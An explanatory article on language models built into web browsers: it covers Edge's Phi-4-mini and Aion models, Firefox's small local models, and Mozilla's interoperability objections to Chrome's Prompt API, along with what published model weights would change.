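Like Google, Microsoft (2025) said it built a model into its browser so that websites could share one download. Edge also waits to download the model until a website first needs it, according to Microsoft's guide to its version of the API. Unlike Gemini Nano, Edge's model, Phi-4-mini, was already on Hugging Face, so nobody had to search Edge's folders for the weights. Its MIT license allows people to use, change and sell it.

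Phi-4-mini was too demanding for many computers because it needed at least 5.5 GB of video memory (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*). Microsoft began testing the smaller Aion in June, including on computers without a graphics processor, and planned to publish the weights in July (Microsoft, 2026). It announced the release on 19 November, also under the MIT license.

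Local Model Watch's *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026) lists the official version under Safetensors and Transformers, the format and library people had tried to use to run Nano. A GGUF version was also available that day, whereas the request for a GGUF version of Nano had ended without one. Local Model Watch's *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B-GGUF」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026) says that llama.cpp needed a patch to run Aion's GGUF version, so publishing the weights had not removed all the technical work.

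By publishing Aion, Microsoft gave up control over how people change it, including by training it not to refuse requests. Microsoft can still protect the parts of its products that are not in the weights. For example, it plans to pair a version of Aion with a separate content-moderation model in Windows.

Firefox uses local models mainly for specific jobs. Its translation feature runs openly available models on the user's computer. In 2024 Mozilla tested a model with about 180 million parameters for describing images in PDFs, and in 2025 it tested link previews generated by SmolLM2, an open model from Hugging Face. These models are much smaller than Nano and less suited to following general instructions, but Mozilla has no secret weights to protect.

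### Mozilla's case against the Prompt API

Mozilla objects to Chrome's approach because of its effect on the web, not because of the risk of theft. *Mozilla frets about Google's push to build AI into Chrome* reports that Mozilla first took a "wait-and-see" position, then opposed the plan after talks with Google's developers failed to change it. CyberInsider quotes Mozilla's Jake Archibald warning of "severe negative consequences" for interoperability, the principle that a website should work in any browser.

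Mozilla's main concern is that developers will write prompts for one company's model. A comment by heresie-dabord quotes an example from Mozilla's discussion of the API, in which a developer used a Gemini model to write announcements for a home automation system with a British voice. The replies sounded American, so the developer explained in the prompt that the voice was British. Gemini then produced an exaggerated imitation of British speech, and the developer had to add more instructions to tone it down.

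Those instructions correct the tendencies of one model and might make another model's replies worse. A developer who tested a website only with Nano might then block other browsers or tell visitors to use Chrome. daily.dev's summary of Mozilla's position compares this to the early 2000s, when websites often checked which browser a visitor was using and behaved differently in each.

Mozilla also objected that developers had to accept Google's prohibited use policy to use the API in Chrome. If other browser makers did the same, a developer might have to follow several companies' rules to use one web feature. Google has since edited the API's page to remove the instruction to acknowledge the policy. Mozilla also argued that Google had overstated developers' support for the API.

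Mozilla proposed more testing through browser extensions before making the API a web standard. It suggested an extension with a similar interface that would let developers choose the model. Choosing the model would make results more predictable, but two websites that chose different models could each require a download of several gigabytes.

The Chrome team replied, in part, that the testing was already under way. CyberInsider reports that Chrome engineer Mike Wasserman pointed to ongoing discussions about interoperability and asked developers to share what they had learned from a year of using the API in extensions. The team also designed the API so that other browsers could use different models. It encourages developers to request structured output or choose tasks, such as writing image captions, where some variation is acceptable.

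Google acknowledges that limited browser support will cause compatibility problems for the foreseeable future. It offers a polyfill, which is code that adds a missing feature to a browser, so that a website can use the same commands in more browsers. But the polyfill has to get its answers from another model, and they may differ from Nano's. Structured output can ensure that every model returns a valid yes or no, but different models may still give different answers.

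Microsoft's experience on Windows supports Mozilla's concern. Al-Joundi says most developers will not have to do anything when Aion replaces the older Phi Silica model. But apps with very specific prompts or their own LoRA adapters will need changes, and developers whose apps depend on Phi Silica's behavior should test them again. If switching between two of Microsoft's own models can require this work, developers can expect at least as much trouble with models from different companies.

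The API still has advantages for users. In a discussion published in W3C TAG's *Prompt API*, one member of the group, which reviews the design of new web features, preferred a local model to a cloud service for privacy and security. Another worried about differences between models, and a third asked what users needed.

Google went ahead with the API in Chrome 148 on 5 May 2026. Shopifreaks' *Google ships Chrome Prompt API embedding Gemini Nano despite formal opposition* (2026) lists Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft among the opponents. Microsoft probably doesn't belong on that list, since it was building the API into Edge, and MDN's *Prompt API*, a reference page for web developers, counts two browser makers as opposed.

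### What published weights would change

If Google published the exact weights that Chrome uses, developers could test their prompts without Chrome and keep old versions of the model for comparison. Other browser makers could also offer the same model, if the license allowed it. Mozilla could already offer Aion in Firefox, but it has no license to offer Nano there.

Google could publish the model's weights while restricting how people use them, as it did with its earlier Gemma models. Aion's MIT license and Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 license have no such restrictions. A browser maker could still set conditions for its own version of the API, but developers could run the same model themselves.

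Published weights could also make websites more dependent on one model. If Firefox and Safari adopted Gemma to match Chrome, developers would have even less reason to test their prompts on other models, and Google would still decide how the next version behaved. The other browsers could keep the old version, but they would then differ from Chrome again.
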